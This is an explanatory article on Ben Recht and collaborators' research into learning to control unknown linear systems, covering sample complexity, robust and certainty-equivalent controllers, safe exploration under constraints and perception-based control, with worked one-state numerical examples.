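# Ben Recht's work on learning-based and safe control, and his view of AI safety

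## The problem: controlling a system that must first be learned

Learning-based control means steering a physical system, such as a drone, a self-driving car or the cooling plant of a data centre, when the designer does not fully know how it behaves and must estimate this from data. Between 2017 and 2020 Benjamin Recht, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on a mathematical version of this problem with Sarah Dean, Horia Mania, Nikolai Matni and Stephen Tu. They wanted to know how many measurements of an unfamiliar machine an engineer needs before she can run it with a guarantee about its behaviour. Recht also writes about machine learning and its dangers for a wider public, mostly on his blog.

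Fear of accidents partly motivated this work. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) noted that learning methods had beaten people at video games and Go, and that engineers now hoped to use them in vehicles and agile robots, where a failure could kill people. Yet there were, in the paper's words, "no clean baselines", meaning that nobody could state the best control performance that a fixed amount of data allows. Without such a baseline, engineers can only compare algorithms case by case. When a robot performs badly, they may not be able to tell whether the cause is a poor algorithm, a software bug or a mechanical flaw.

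In his April 2018 Leipzig talk, *The statistical foundations of learning to control*, Recht identified "how well one must know a system in order to control it" as the missing knowledge and "robust, safe learning systems" as the eventual aim. In *Optimization Perspectives on Learning to Control*, his tutorial that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, he also asked how a system can acquire new information safely, since the experiments from which an engineer learns most about a machine may also break it.

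Both halves of the problem, learning a system and controlling it, had long been studied. System identification, the field that estimates dynamics from measurements, had mostly produced asymptotic results, which show that the estimates become correct as the data grow without limit but not how wrong they are after fifty experiments. Robust control, the design of controllers that work for a whole family of possible systems, could stabilise such a family, but Dean and colleagues knew of no result that tied the loss of performance to the size of the model error. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter had made the closest earlier attempt to combine learning and control, with a guarantee from finite data. However, his method designed the controller as if the estimated model were exact, and his analysis implicitly assumed that the controlled system shrinks every deviation at every step, which is close to impossible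 to verify in practice. In July 2017, Tu, Recht and two co-authors had already taken a first step in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification*, where they studied how many noisy samples of a stable system are needed to build a simple model that is good enough for control.

### State, feedback and cost

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it completely at one moment. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht (2026) writes that the next state depends only on the present state, the present input and some noise. *The Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Recht, 2018) gives the example of a small drone moving up and down. The state is the drone's height and vertical velocity, and the input is the force of its propellers. A gust of wind would be a disturbance. Feedback means choosing each input based on the latest measured state, so the controller corrects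 for the gust after it strikes, even if nobody predicted it.

The group studied systems in which these quantities combine linearly:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Here x is the state, u is the input, and w is the disturbance, which the 2017 paper models as Gaussian noise that is independent from one step to the next. The matrices A and B describe the dynamics. For the drone, they encode Newton's laws. The next height is the current height plus the velocity, and the next velocity is the current velocity plus the net force divided by the mass.

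Few machines are exactly linear, but many are nearly linear over their operating range, and engineers work hard to make them so. Recht also had another reason for starting with linear models. In *The Linearization Principle*, Recht (2018) argued that a learning algorithm that "does crazy things" on linear models will also do crazy things on complicated nonlinear ones. He presented this test as necessary but not sufficient, so failure on a linear system counts heavily against a method, but success does not show that the method will work on a walking robot.

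The controller also needs a goal. In the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, the goal is to keep the following cost as small as possible, on average over an unlimited run:

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The first term penalises deviation of the state from its target, the second penalises effort, and the matrices Q and R set their relative weight. Matni, in *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, illustrated this with a server farm, where the state is each server's temperature deviation and the input is cooling. His slide labelled the first term "don't burn servers" and the second "don't burn $$$". The designer chooses the weights, and Recht says of cost functions in general that they are "completely made up". He favours quadratic ones because they make the problem easy to solve, and because random disturbances then raise the cost without changing which input is best.

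When the designer knows A and B, the problem has an exact solution, and a system with a single state is enough to show where it comes from. Write a, b, q and r for the four matrices, now plain numbers. Leave the disturbance aside, since it does not affect the choice of input, and suppose that the cheapest possible future from state x costs m x², for some number m still to be found. An input u costs r u² now and moves the state to ax + bu, from which the future costs m(ax + bu)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives a rule proportional to the state:

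u = kx, with k = −abm / (r + b²m)

The number m must also be consistent with itself one step earlier, which requires

m = q + a²m − (abm)² / (r + b²m)

This is the Riccati equation. Its matrix form is M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA, and the optimal controller is u = Kx with the gain K = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA. An engineer can compute K once, before the machine starts, and use it indefinitely.

With this controller, the system follows xₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)xₜ + wₜ, so each step multiplies the effect of past disturbances by A + BK. The system is stable if these effects shrink to zero over time, which happens exactly when every eigenvalue of A + BK is smaller than one in magnitude. If the effects grow instead, the state can grow without bound. For a single state variable, stability means that the closed-loop factor a + bk lies between −1 and 1.

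All of this assumes that A and B are known. Dean and colleagues dropped that assumption. They considered an engineer who can run N separate experiments on the machine, each starting from rest and lasting T steps, with any inputs she chooses, and must then commit to a controller. They asked what long-run cost she can achieve using only those data. Their method, Coarse-ID control, estimates a model from the data, bounds the model's error, and designs a controller that accounts for that error.

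### What "safe" means in this work

The papers use words such as "safe" and "reliable" for three different guarantees. The most basic is stability, which requires a controller designed on an estimated model to stabilise the real machine too. This is automatic when the model is exact. Otherwise, stability depends on the true matrix A + BK, which the engineer cannot compute.

A stronger guarantee limits the suboptimality gap. If J★ is the cost of the best controller for the true system and Ĵ is the cost of the one designed from data, the 2017 paper bounds the relative gap (Ĵ − J★)/J★. An unstable system has an infinite long-run cost, so any finite bound on the gap also guarantees stability. Stability alone does not bound the gap, because a stable system can still have an arbitrarily high cost. Both guarantees hold with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, because an unlucky set of experiments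 can always produce a misleading model.

A quadratic cost penalises large deviations, but a low average cost does not rule out a rare one, and the formula for the input u can call for more force than a drone's rotors can produce. In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) therefore use a stricter definition of safety, in which state and input must stay inside a specified region at every step. They require this for every sequence of disturbances up to a fixed size, while still minimising the average cost. The disturbances must be bounded because Gaussian noise has no largest value, so over an unlimited run it will eventually push the state past any limit. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) continues work on this constrained problem and cites the group's papers.

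### How a small error in the model destabilises a system

Recht (2018), in *Coarse-ID Control*, used a data centre to show why an engineer cannot simply fit a model and trust it. The same system, with three states, appears in the 2017 paper. Without cooling, each temperature deviation grows by 1 percent per step and slightly affects its neighbours. The cost function puts a weight of 0.001 on temperature and 1 on cooling. An ordinary least-squares fit to noisy data may put one of the growth factors below 1. The designer then concludes that this part of the system settles by itself and, because the cost function penalises cooling heavily, supplies very little of it, with a result Recht calls a "catastrophe".

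With the system reduced to one state, we can check the mechanism by hand. This arithmetic is not in the papers; it uses only the two scalar formulas above, with a = 1.01, b = 1, q = 0.001 and r = 1. The Riccati equation becomes m² − 0.0211m − 0.001 = 0, whose positive root is about 0.0439. The optimal gain is then −0.0425, and the closed-loop factor is 1.01 − 0.0425, or about 0.968, so a deviation halves every 21 steps.

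Suppose the designer's data lead her to believe that a = 0.95. Her equation is then m² + 0.0965m − 0.001 = 0, with a root of about 0.0094, and she picks a gain of −0.0089. She calculates a closed-loop factor of 0.941, which looks even better than the optimum. The true factor is 1.01 − 0.0089, or about 1.001, so any deviation in temperature keeps growing. It doubles about every 620 steps, compared with every 70 without cooling. In a trial of 100 steps it would grow by only 12 percent, which is easy to miss among random disturbances.

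Other wrong estimates do very different amounts of damage:

| Designer's estimate of a | Gain k | True closed-loop factor | Long-run cost, as a multiple of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | −0.1416 | 0.868 | 1.95 |
| 1.01 (correct) | −0.0425 | 0.968 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.0228 | 0.987 | 1.36 |
| 0.97 | −0.0133 | 0.997 | 4.08 |
| 0.95 | −0.0089 | 1.001 | infinite |

A designer can get the sign of the growth wrong and still build a stable controller. If she estimates 0.99, she believes the system settles without control, but her controller still stabilizes it at 36 percent extra cost. Stability is lost when the estimate falls to about 0.957, and the cost grows without limit as the estimate approaches that value from above. The direction of the error therefore matters as much as its size. An estimate that is 0.06 too high roughly doubles the cost, while one that is 0.06 too low produces a controller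 that fails to stabilize the system. Data can give the designer a likely bound on the size of her error but not its direction, so she has to prepare for the worse one.

The example depends on a heavy penalty for cooling. If temperature and cooling carried equal weight, the designer who believes 0.95 would choose a gain of about −0.58, the true factor would be about 0.43, and her mistake would hardly matter. The danger comes from combining a penalty that favors as little cooling as possible with a model that makes this look safe.

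Even the optimal controller, built on the correct model, does not guarantee that the temperature stays within a hard limit. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the disturbance at each step to +1 or −1. The temperature deviation then has a standard deviation of about 4, but the worst possible sequence of tosses drives it towards 31. If the servers fail at a deviation of 20, the fastest way to reach that from zero is 32 identical tosses in a row, though mixed sequences can also reach it over more steps. Such a failure is very unlikely in any short stretch of operation, but minimizing the LQR cost does not rule it out.

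## Designing a controller from an estimated model

The designer in the one-state example treated an estimate of 0.95 as the true value. Under Coarse-ID control, she would first have bounded the estimate's error and then designed the controller to allow for it.

### Estimating the model and its error

In Dean and colleagues' procedure, the engineer runs N experiments of T steps each, applying random Gaussian inputs and recording the states. She then uses least squares to find the matrices Â and B̂ that best predict each recorded state from the previous state and input.

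The successive states of one run depend on each other and on the very matrices that the engineer wants to learn, which makes the error of this estimate hard to analyse. The group therefore proved its bound for a simpler estimator that keeps only the last transition of each run, so that the N data points are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, its errors satisfy

‖Â − A‖ ≤ (16σ_w / √λ) · √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N)

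‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ (16σ_w / σ_u) · √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N)

Here n is the number of states, p is the number of inputs, and σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the disturbance and the test inputs. The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Both errors shrink as √((n + p)/N), so halving them takes four times as many experiments, and reaching the same error on a machine with twice as many states and inputs takes about twice as many. This dependence on size looks like the best possible, since there are n(n + p) unknown numbers and each experiment gives n measurements.

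The quantity λ measures how far inputs and disturbances together move the state in the direction where it moves least. With one state it equals (σ_u²b² + σ_w²)(1 + a² + … + a²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾). Over six steps the second factor is 6.3 for a = 1.01 but only 1.3 for a = 0.5, so the system with a = 0.5 needs almost five times as many experiments for the same bound on a. This suggests that less stable systems are easier to identify, because a system that amplifies its inputs gives a stronger signal against the same noise. Earlier theory had suggested that more stable systems are easier to identify.

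The bound's rate is informative, but its constants are far too large to use. For the three-state data centre, with unit noise and 95 percent confidence, the bound requires at least 119 experiments. With 119, it guarantees only that B̂ is within about 11 of the true B, whose entries are all zeros and ones. Guaranteeing an error within 0.1 would take about 1.5 million experiments.

In their simulations Dean and colleagues therefore estimated the error with the bootstrap, a standard statistical resampling method. They treated the fitted model as real, simulated a new set of experiments from it, fitted a second model to the simulated data and measured the distance between the two models. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the distances as the error bound. For the data centre, these bounds settled at about twice the true error. Bootstrap bounds lack the proof behind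 the theoretical bounds, which the group still recommended for mission-critical systems.

### Searching over responses instead of gains

The engineer now has a model and two error bounds, ε_A and ε_B. Ideally she would choose the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over all systems within those bounds, but that problem is computationally intractable. System level synthesis (SLS) replaces it with a slightly more conservative problem that a computer can solve.

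The gain K is an awkward thing to search over. A disturbance that struck j steps ago contributes (A + BK)ʲ⁻¹w to the present state, so the cost depends on high powers of K and is not convex. In SLS the designer chooses the responses themselves. Let Φₓ(j) be the effect of a disturbance on the state j steps later, and Φᵤ(j) its effect on the input. They must satisfy

Φₓ(1) = I,  Φₓ(j+1) = AΦₓ(j) + BΦᵤ(j)

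Every stabilising linear controller produces a pair of responses that satisfies these equations and decays to zero. Conversely, every such pair comes from a stabilising controller, which the designer can compute as Φᵤ divided by Φₓ in the frequency domain. Because the equations are linear, any average of two permitted pairs is also permitted, and the LQR cost is a convex function of the responses. Any locally best solution is therefore also the best overall.

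The designer computes these responses for Â and B̂, but the real system follows A and B. At every step, the difference adds a disturbance, (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u. This disturbance changes x and u, which produces a further disturbance. If each one is at most γ times as large as the one before, with γ < 1, the total stays finite, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The requirement that γ < 1 is called the small-gain condition. The designer can check it without knowing the true system, since γ depends only on her computed responses and her error bounds.

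Control theorists measure the amplification with the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which a stable system can magnify the energy of a signal. For one state with a closed-loop factor c between 0 and 1, the norm is 1/(1 − c). When b is known exactly, the condition becomes ε_A/(1 − c) < 1. The designer who believed a = 0.95 expected a closed-loop factor of 0.941, which gives an amplification of 17. With an error bound of 0.06, the product is 1.02, so her controller fails the test, and it did fail to stabilise the machine.

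The robust design minimises the cost on the estimated model multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), subject to the small-gain condition. For each fixed γ this is a convex problem, and a one-dimensional search finds the best γ. If the same designer were restricted to a fixed gain, she would now choose about −0.073 instead of −0.0089. The true closed-loop factor is then 0.937, and the average cost is 18 percent above the best possible. If her estimate of 0.95 had been right, the average cost with this gain would have been nearly three times the optimum. These calculations, like the others for the one-state system, are not in the papers.

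Some of this caution is avoidable in principle, because the condition uses only the size of the model error and not the fact that the error is the same at every step. Dean and colleagues expected a more precise description of the uncertainty to give considerably less conservative controllers.

### The guarantee and the simulation

The group's main result, Theorem 4.1, bounds what this caution can cost. Let K★ be the optimal gain for the true system, and define

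ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K★‖) · ‖(zI − A − BK★)⁻¹‖_H∞

The last factor is the H-infinity norm of the optimal closed loop, from disturbance to state. If ζ is at most 1/5, the robust controller stabilises the true system and satisfies

(J − J★)/J★ ≤ 5ζ

In this theorem, J is the square root of the average cost. At the edge of the permitted range, J may be twice J★, so the average cost may be four times the best.

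The proof compares the designed controller with the optimal controller for the true system. When ζ is small, the optimal controller passes the small-gain test on the estimated model, so it is a candidate in the optimisation. The controller that the optimisation produces therefore has a worst-case bound at least as good. Moving from the true system to the model and back loosens the bound each time by a factor close to 1 when ζ is small.

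The theorem and the estimation bounds together give a relative gap that shrinks as 1/√N. Heavily damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate, and the reverse is true of unstable systems, so the bound is most favourable for systems between these extremes.

The theorem covers only a narrow range of errors in the one-state example. The optimal closed-loop factor of 0.968 gives an amplification of about 31, so with b known, the theorem applies only if the error in a is below about 0.0065. The certainty-equivalent controller, designed as if the estimate were exact, stabilises this system until the estimate is 0.053 too low, which is about eight times the theorem's limit.

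Dean and colleagues simulated the three-state, marginally unstable data centre and repeated the identification 100 times, with runs of six steps. After 60 runs per identification, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases. In the other 20 or so, the user got no warning from the ordinary design procedure, although she could have applied the small-gain test afterwards. When the error bounds are too large for the robust method, its optimisation problem has no solution and the software reports this, so an engineer knows she needs more data before she switches the machine on.

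When the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilise the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust ones. The group also tried fixing γ at 0.999, which requires little more than stability and otherwise minimises the cost on the estimated model. This variant performed nearly an order of magnitude better than the version covered by the theorem, and the group could not explain why.

### Why certainty equivalence wins once the model is good

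Two years later, three members of the group explained this result in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019). They proved that the suboptimality gap of the certainty-equivalent controller is of order ε², where ε bounds the error in both matrices. The guarantee for the robust controller is of order ε. Since ε falls as 1/√N, the gap falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N, so ten times as much data reduces it tenfold instead of about threefold. The variant with γ = 0.999 did well because, when the error is small, its stability requirement no longer restricts the design and it returns the certainty-equivalent controller.

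The reason for the square is visible with one state. If a controller uses gain k instead of the optimal k★, its average cost exceeds the optimum by

σ_w² (r + b²m)(k − k★)² / (1 − (a + bk)²)

where m is the solution of the Riccati equation. A small model error shifts the gain in proportion, and the cost grows with the square of that shift because k★ is the bottom of a smooth valley. In the running example, an estimate of a that is 0.006 too low raises the average cost by about 2.4 percent, and one that is 0.003 too low raises it by about 0.6 percent. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The denominator accounts for the danger at larger errors, since it falls to zero as the true closed-loop factor approaches 1.

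The faster rate requires a much smaller ε. In the one-state example, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues can apply only when ε is below about 0.0008, compared with 0.0065 for the robust guarantee. Their bound also grows much faster as the system becomes harder to control. They concluded that robustness to model error matters when uncertainty is moderate, which agrees with the failures in the 2017 simulation.

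Later work has confirmed the ranking for good models. In their 2022 survey, *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues report that least squares followed by certainty equivalence is optimal up to constant factors, once there are enough data. They call robust designs safer in general when only a coarse model is available, and note that nobody knows whether the robust controller's rate is actually slower or the proof is just loose. The differing advice in the two papers therefore applies at different stages, and an engineer can't directly tell which stage she is in, because the thresholds depend on the true system.

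Mania and colleagues extended their result to the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which the controller receives only noisy measurements y = Cx + v of part of the state. It must estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement. The designer must also learn C and the filter's gain, and can learn them only up to a change of coordinates. The gap is again of order ε². To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for LQG. How small ε must be depends on the system, so the result is consistent with John Doyle's finding that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin of robustness.

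Some of these systems need a lot of data whatever method is used. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on the extra cost of any algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller. The bound combines how sensitive the cost is to each parameter with how uncertain that parameter remains given the data. It implies that several systems considered fragile in robust control theory need very many samples. The bound also suggests that certainty equivalence is asymptotically optimal for LQG, so more cautious design would not remove the need for data, though better experiments or a machine built to be easier to control might.

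### Learning while the machine runs

So far, the engineer has run experiments first and then fixed a controller. If the machine must learn while operating, its performance is measured by regret, the total extra cost over T steps compared with the optimal controller. A common strategy is to add random noise of variance s² to the control inputs, so that the data remain informative, and to update the model from time to time.

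The noise adds about Ts² to the regret and leaves a model error of about 1/(s√T). The group's first analysis used the robust controller, whose gap is proportional to the error, so the imperfect model adds about T · 1/(s√T) = √T/s. The two terms balance when s² is about T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). With certainty equivalence, the gap is proportional to the squared error, so the second term falls to 1/s². The terms then balance when s² is about T^(−1/2), which gives regret of order √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and co-authors with first noticing that this simple scheme attains √T. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári had reached the same rate in 2011, but with an algorithm that nobody knew how to run efficiently.

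The noise is necessary because, under a fixed gain u = kx, the data determine only the sum a + bk. With the optimal gain of −0.0425, a system with a = 1.0525 and b = 2 behaves exactly like the true one with a = 1.01 and b = 1, yet its own optimal gain is about −0.065. A learner that always uses its current best guess may never identify which system it has. Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that, for fully unknown systems, no algorithm can improve on √T in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

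Learning can be faster when the data collected under optimal control suffice to identify the optimal gain, even if they do not identify the whole model. For this case, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) showed in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* that certainty equivalence with a short initial exploration phase achieves an expected regret of order log² T. For example, with one state and no penalty on the input, the optimal gain is −a/b. Small errors that the data cannot reveal scale a and b by the same factor, so this ratio does not change. The algorithm still needs a stabilising controller to start from, and it returns to that controller permanently if the state grows too large.

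### Learning without a model

Model-free methods don't estimate A and B. They try a gain, observe the cost, and adjust the gain in the direction that seems to lower the cost. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) argues that these methods have a practical advantage, because a good one should improve steadily from the start, while a model-based learner must collect many measurements before its first improvement.

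Their theoretical guarantees have improved greatly. Early analyses showed that about 1/g⁴ cost evaluations were enough to come within g of the optimal cost, and later ones lowered this to about 1/g². *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2025) reduced it to about 1/g, using one noisy cost evaluation per update. Earlier methods with this rate compared two controllers under identical random conditions, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. The new result applies to a version of LQR that discounts future costs, and it requires an initial controller that already stabilises the system.

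The same authors, Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, then removed the second requirement in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025). They solve a sequence of short control problems backwards in time, so every cost stays finite even under an unstable gain. Their method needs about 1/d² samples to find a gain within distance d of the optimal one. Because the cost gap g grows with d², this is again about 1/g samples. The method assumes that the learner can restart the system from random states and observe the total cost of each run.

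Certainty equivalence also needs about 1/g samples, so both approaches now scale the same way with g, though a policy gradient sample is an evaluation of a whole run's cost and a certainty equivalence sample is a recorded transition. Their sample requirements can still scale differently with the size of the system. Tsiamis and colleagues describe a comparison by Tu and Recht on a simplified LQR problem with no penalty on inputs, in which a standard policy gradient method needed more samples than certainty equivalence by a factor polynomial in the dimension. Some recent methods also share features of both approaches. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) estimates only the matrix blocks needed for each update and reuses one dataset throughout.

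### Where the guarantees apply

The 2017 guarantee assumes that the engineer can return the machine to rest before each experiment. This keeps the runs independent and stops an unstable system from drifting too far during data collection. The assumption suits a drone on a test bench better than a data centre in service. Later analyses handle a single long run when sensors measure the whole state. Tsiamis and colleagues listed learning from a single run as an open problem for strongly unstable systems with partial measurements. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) still notes a lack of sample-complexity results for unknown, partly observed systems.

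Linearity is the harder assumption to check. All these bounds are derived by assuming that some pair of matrices A and B describes the machine exactly, apart from random noise. The bootstrap cannot test this assumption because it generates its artificial experiments from the fitted linear model. If the real machine is nonlinear, the bootstrap may give a small error estimate even though no choice of A and B can describe the machine correctly.

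## Keeping within limits while learning, and when the sensor is learned

A controller can be stable and perform well on average but still fly a drone into a ceiling. Learning makes this more likely, because an engineer can only find out how a machine responds by applying inputs that the state does not dictate. The 2017 method cannot guarantee that a hard limit is met, because its Gaussian test inputs are unbounded. In their work on the constrained LQR problem, Dean and colleagues looked for a way to keep applying test inputs while guaranteeing that the state and input stay within fixed limits.

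### Exploring inside a constraint

The engineer begins with a rough model and a bound on its error. Dean and colleagues write that without such prior knowledge, "guaranteeing safety in any form would be impossible". In the one-state system, for example, if she does not know the sign of b, she cannot tell whether a positive input raises or lowers the state, and an unstable machine may cross its limit while she finds out.

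She then applies the input u = Kx + η, where η is random noise bounded by a chosen size σ_η. The controller pulls the state back while the noise moves it around. She collects all the data in one continuous run, without returning the system to rest between experiments, and uses least squares to fit a better model.

To choose the controller, she again searches over closed-loop responses, as in SLS. With one state, the worst possible sequence of disturbances moves the state by the sum |Φₓ(1)| + |Φₓ(2)| + … times the largest disturbance σ_w. This sum is convex in the responses, so a solver can enforce a limit on it. The same holds for the input.

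Model error acts as an additional disturbance, which the small-gain argument bounds as before. A hard limit applies to a signal's peak rather than its energy, so this part of the design uses the L1 norm, the largest factor by which a system can magnify a peak. Let τ be a bound on the size of the disturbance caused by model error, relative to the total disturbance that produces it. If τ < 1 and the machine starts at zero, the designer must plan for disturbances of size σ_w/(1 − τ) instead of σ_w and tighten the constraints accordingly.

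By Theorem 2.2 of the paper, any controller that satisfies these tightened constraints, with both τ and the earlier stability factor γ below 1, stabilises the true system and keeps its state and input within their limits. A solution to the convex problem therefore certifies that the controller is safe, and the engineer needs no separate check. The theorem requires linear dynamics, disturbances no larger than σ_w and a true system within the stated error bounds.

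Suppose the engineer estimates a = 1, knows that b = 1, and uses the gain −0.5, which gives her model a closed-loop factor of 0.5. If the state starts at zero and disturbances are at most 1, the state stays within 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If her estimate of a may be wrong by up to 0.1, then τ = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the bound becomes 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5. This is exactly the worst case, since the true factor may be 0.6 and 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the limit is 3, the total disturbance can be as large as 3/2.5 = 1.2, so she can add exploration noise of up to 0.2.

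The table repeats this calculation for other errors. Its last column uses the paper's learning guarantee, under which the time needed to reach a given accuracy scales as 1/σ_η², ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Possible error in a | τ | Bound on the state without exploration | Largest safe exploration noise | Relative time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.22 | 0.35 | 2 |
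| 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 2.86 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 3.33 | none | – |

An engineer who knows little about her machine must explore gently, so she learns slowly. In the last row, she has no certificate even without exploring. A stronger gain would help because it shrinks the closed-loop factor, but it needs larger inputs, which are also limited. The numbers in this section's small examples are not in the papers.

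The certificate depends on the bounds she enters being correct. If she enters an error bound of 0.1 but the true error is 0.3, the closed-loop factor is 0.8 and the state can reach 5, or 6 with the exploration noise. The solver would still report a safe design, because its calculation doesn't use the true value of a.

The method can also be too cautious when the machine starts away from zero, because the tightening grows with the starting state. In the example, the certified bound without exploration is 3 from a start at 2, although the state can't actually exceed 2.5. An older approach comes from model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead. It bounds the effect of model error by assuming that the state may be anywhere inside its limits, so looser limits make its prediction more pessimistic. In the example, it gives a bound of 2.6 for either start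 with a limit of 3, but would give 4 with a limit of 10. Dean and colleagues suggest that a designer could switch to whichever method is less conservative.

### What the exploration buys

After a run of T steps, the error in A and B is at most of order

(σ_w / σ_η) · √((n + p)/T)

times a factor that depends on the learning controller, again ignoring logarithms. The engineer designs a final controller from the improved model. Its extra cost satisfies

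(J − J★)/J★ ≤ 4√2 (1 + M)(ε_A + ε_B‖K★‖)‖Φₓ★‖ + M

provided that the errors are small enough. J★ is now the cost of the best linear controller that respects the constraints on the true system, and J is again the square root of an average cost. The first term is the familiar price of model error and shrinks as 1/√T. The number M is the relative cost of tightening the constraints, which an engineer would pay even if she designed on the true model. It drops to zero once the optimal controller fits inside the tightened limits. If the optimal controller runs right up to a limit, M stays positive for any nonzero error.

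The group tested the method in simulation on a double integrator, a simple model of a moving body in which the input sets the acceleration. The states, position and velocity, had to stay between −8 and 8 and the input between −4 and 4, with disturbances of up to 0.1 and initial model errors of 0.1. The controller kept within the limits while adding exploration noise of up to 0.5, and the estimation error fell over 400 trials. With the error down to 0.001 and the exploration switched off, the system could safely start closer to its limits. M changed abruptly in this example. The tightened problem had no solution with errors of 0.05 or more, but the loss was close to zero with errors below 0.03. So the margin may mostly affect whether a safe design exists, and have much less effect on how well it performs.

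### Improving the controller during the run

The engineer in this scheme keeps one cautious controller until the learning ends. She cannot simply replace it whenever her model improves, because switching between two safe controllers can be unsafe. With a = b = 1, disturbances of at most 1 and an input limit of 1, a gain of −0.5 keeps the state within 2 and the input within 1, while a gain of −1 keeps both within 1. Each controller is safe when the state starts at zero, but switching from the first to the second when the state is near 2 would require an input of nearly 2, which exceeds the limit.

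*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) solved this by changing the controller slowly. The algorithm finds an intermediate controller that is safe under both the old and the new model bounds, moves to it in small steps, and then moves to the new controller. An extra margin in the constraints covers the effect of the steps. The input limits always hold, and the state limits hold with a chosen high probability, because the model's error bounds may fail. The initial uncertainty must be small enough that a single known controller stabilises every system within it.

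Li and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for the unconstrained problem. It explores at a constant noise level for about T^(2/3) steps, which adds about T^(2/3) to the regret and leaves a model error of about T^(−1/3). They bound the loss per step by an amount proportional to that error, so the remaining steps add about T · T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3) as well. Without constraints, the loss grows only with the squared error, because the slope is zero at the optimum. A constraint can place the optimum where the slope is not zero, and backing away by a small margin then increases the loss in proportion to the margin.

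In April 2026, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* achieved √T regret for systems with several states and inputs, but with a weaker constraint. The disturbances are Gaussian, and each limit must hold with a stated probability at every step. For a limit of 3 and a probability of 99 percent, the standard deviation of the state must stay below about 1.29. Over a thousand steps, the constraint permits ten violations on average, which may be acceptable for a limit on temperature but not for a limit on the distance to a person.

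The algorithm first computes the best-performing behaviour that the data leave possible, which is an optimistic choice. It then blends this with the behaviour of a known safe controller until the mixture meets the limits despite the remaining uncertainty. The losses from model error add up to only about √T. The same paper reports that Schiffer and Janson achieved √T in 2025 with constraints that hold for every permitted disturbance, but only for one state and one input, and it is unclear whether their approach extends to larger systems. For those systems, algorithms have so far achieved √T only with limits that the machine may occasionally cross.

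### When a camera supplies the state

Everything above assumes the controller receives the true state. A self-driving car has to infer its position from images, often with a neural network, but its mechanics may be well understood. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) therefore took A and B as known and instead learned a perception map, a function that turns an image into an estimate of part of the state, such as position.

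They treated the map as a sensor with an error e and assumed that this error changes gradually near the training data. If the error is at most R₀ at the training states, then at a distance D from the nearest one it is at most R₀ + S·D, where S is a bound on the error's slope. The assumption applies only up to some distance r. To estimate S, they proposed sampling on a dense grid around each training state, taking the steepest slope observed and adding a margin. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

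The guarantee rests on a loop. Small sensor errors keep the car near the states it visited in training, and staying near those states keeps the sensor errors small. Let φ be the largest factor by which the controlled system turns a sensor error into a deviation of the state, and let d be the farthest that the car would stray from the training data with a perfect sensor. Then D ≤ d + φ(R₀ + S·D), and if φS < 1 this gives

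D ≤ (d + φR₀) / (1 − φS)

If the right-hand side is at most r, the car never leaves the region where the error model applies. With d = 0.5 metres, R₀ = 0.1 metres, S = 0.2 and φ = 2, the bound on its distance from the training data is about 1.2 metres. The bound rises to 3.5 metres at S = 0.4, and there is no bound at S = 0.5. Nothing limits the error beyond r, so a car that leaves the region may receive a worse estimate, steer further away because of it, and then receive an even worse one.

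Small-gain arguments are usually conservative, but Dean and colleagues showed that the condition on φ cannot be relaxed in general. For a class of systems that includes the double integrator, they constructed a sensor error with slope S that makes the target state unstable as soon as the condition fails.

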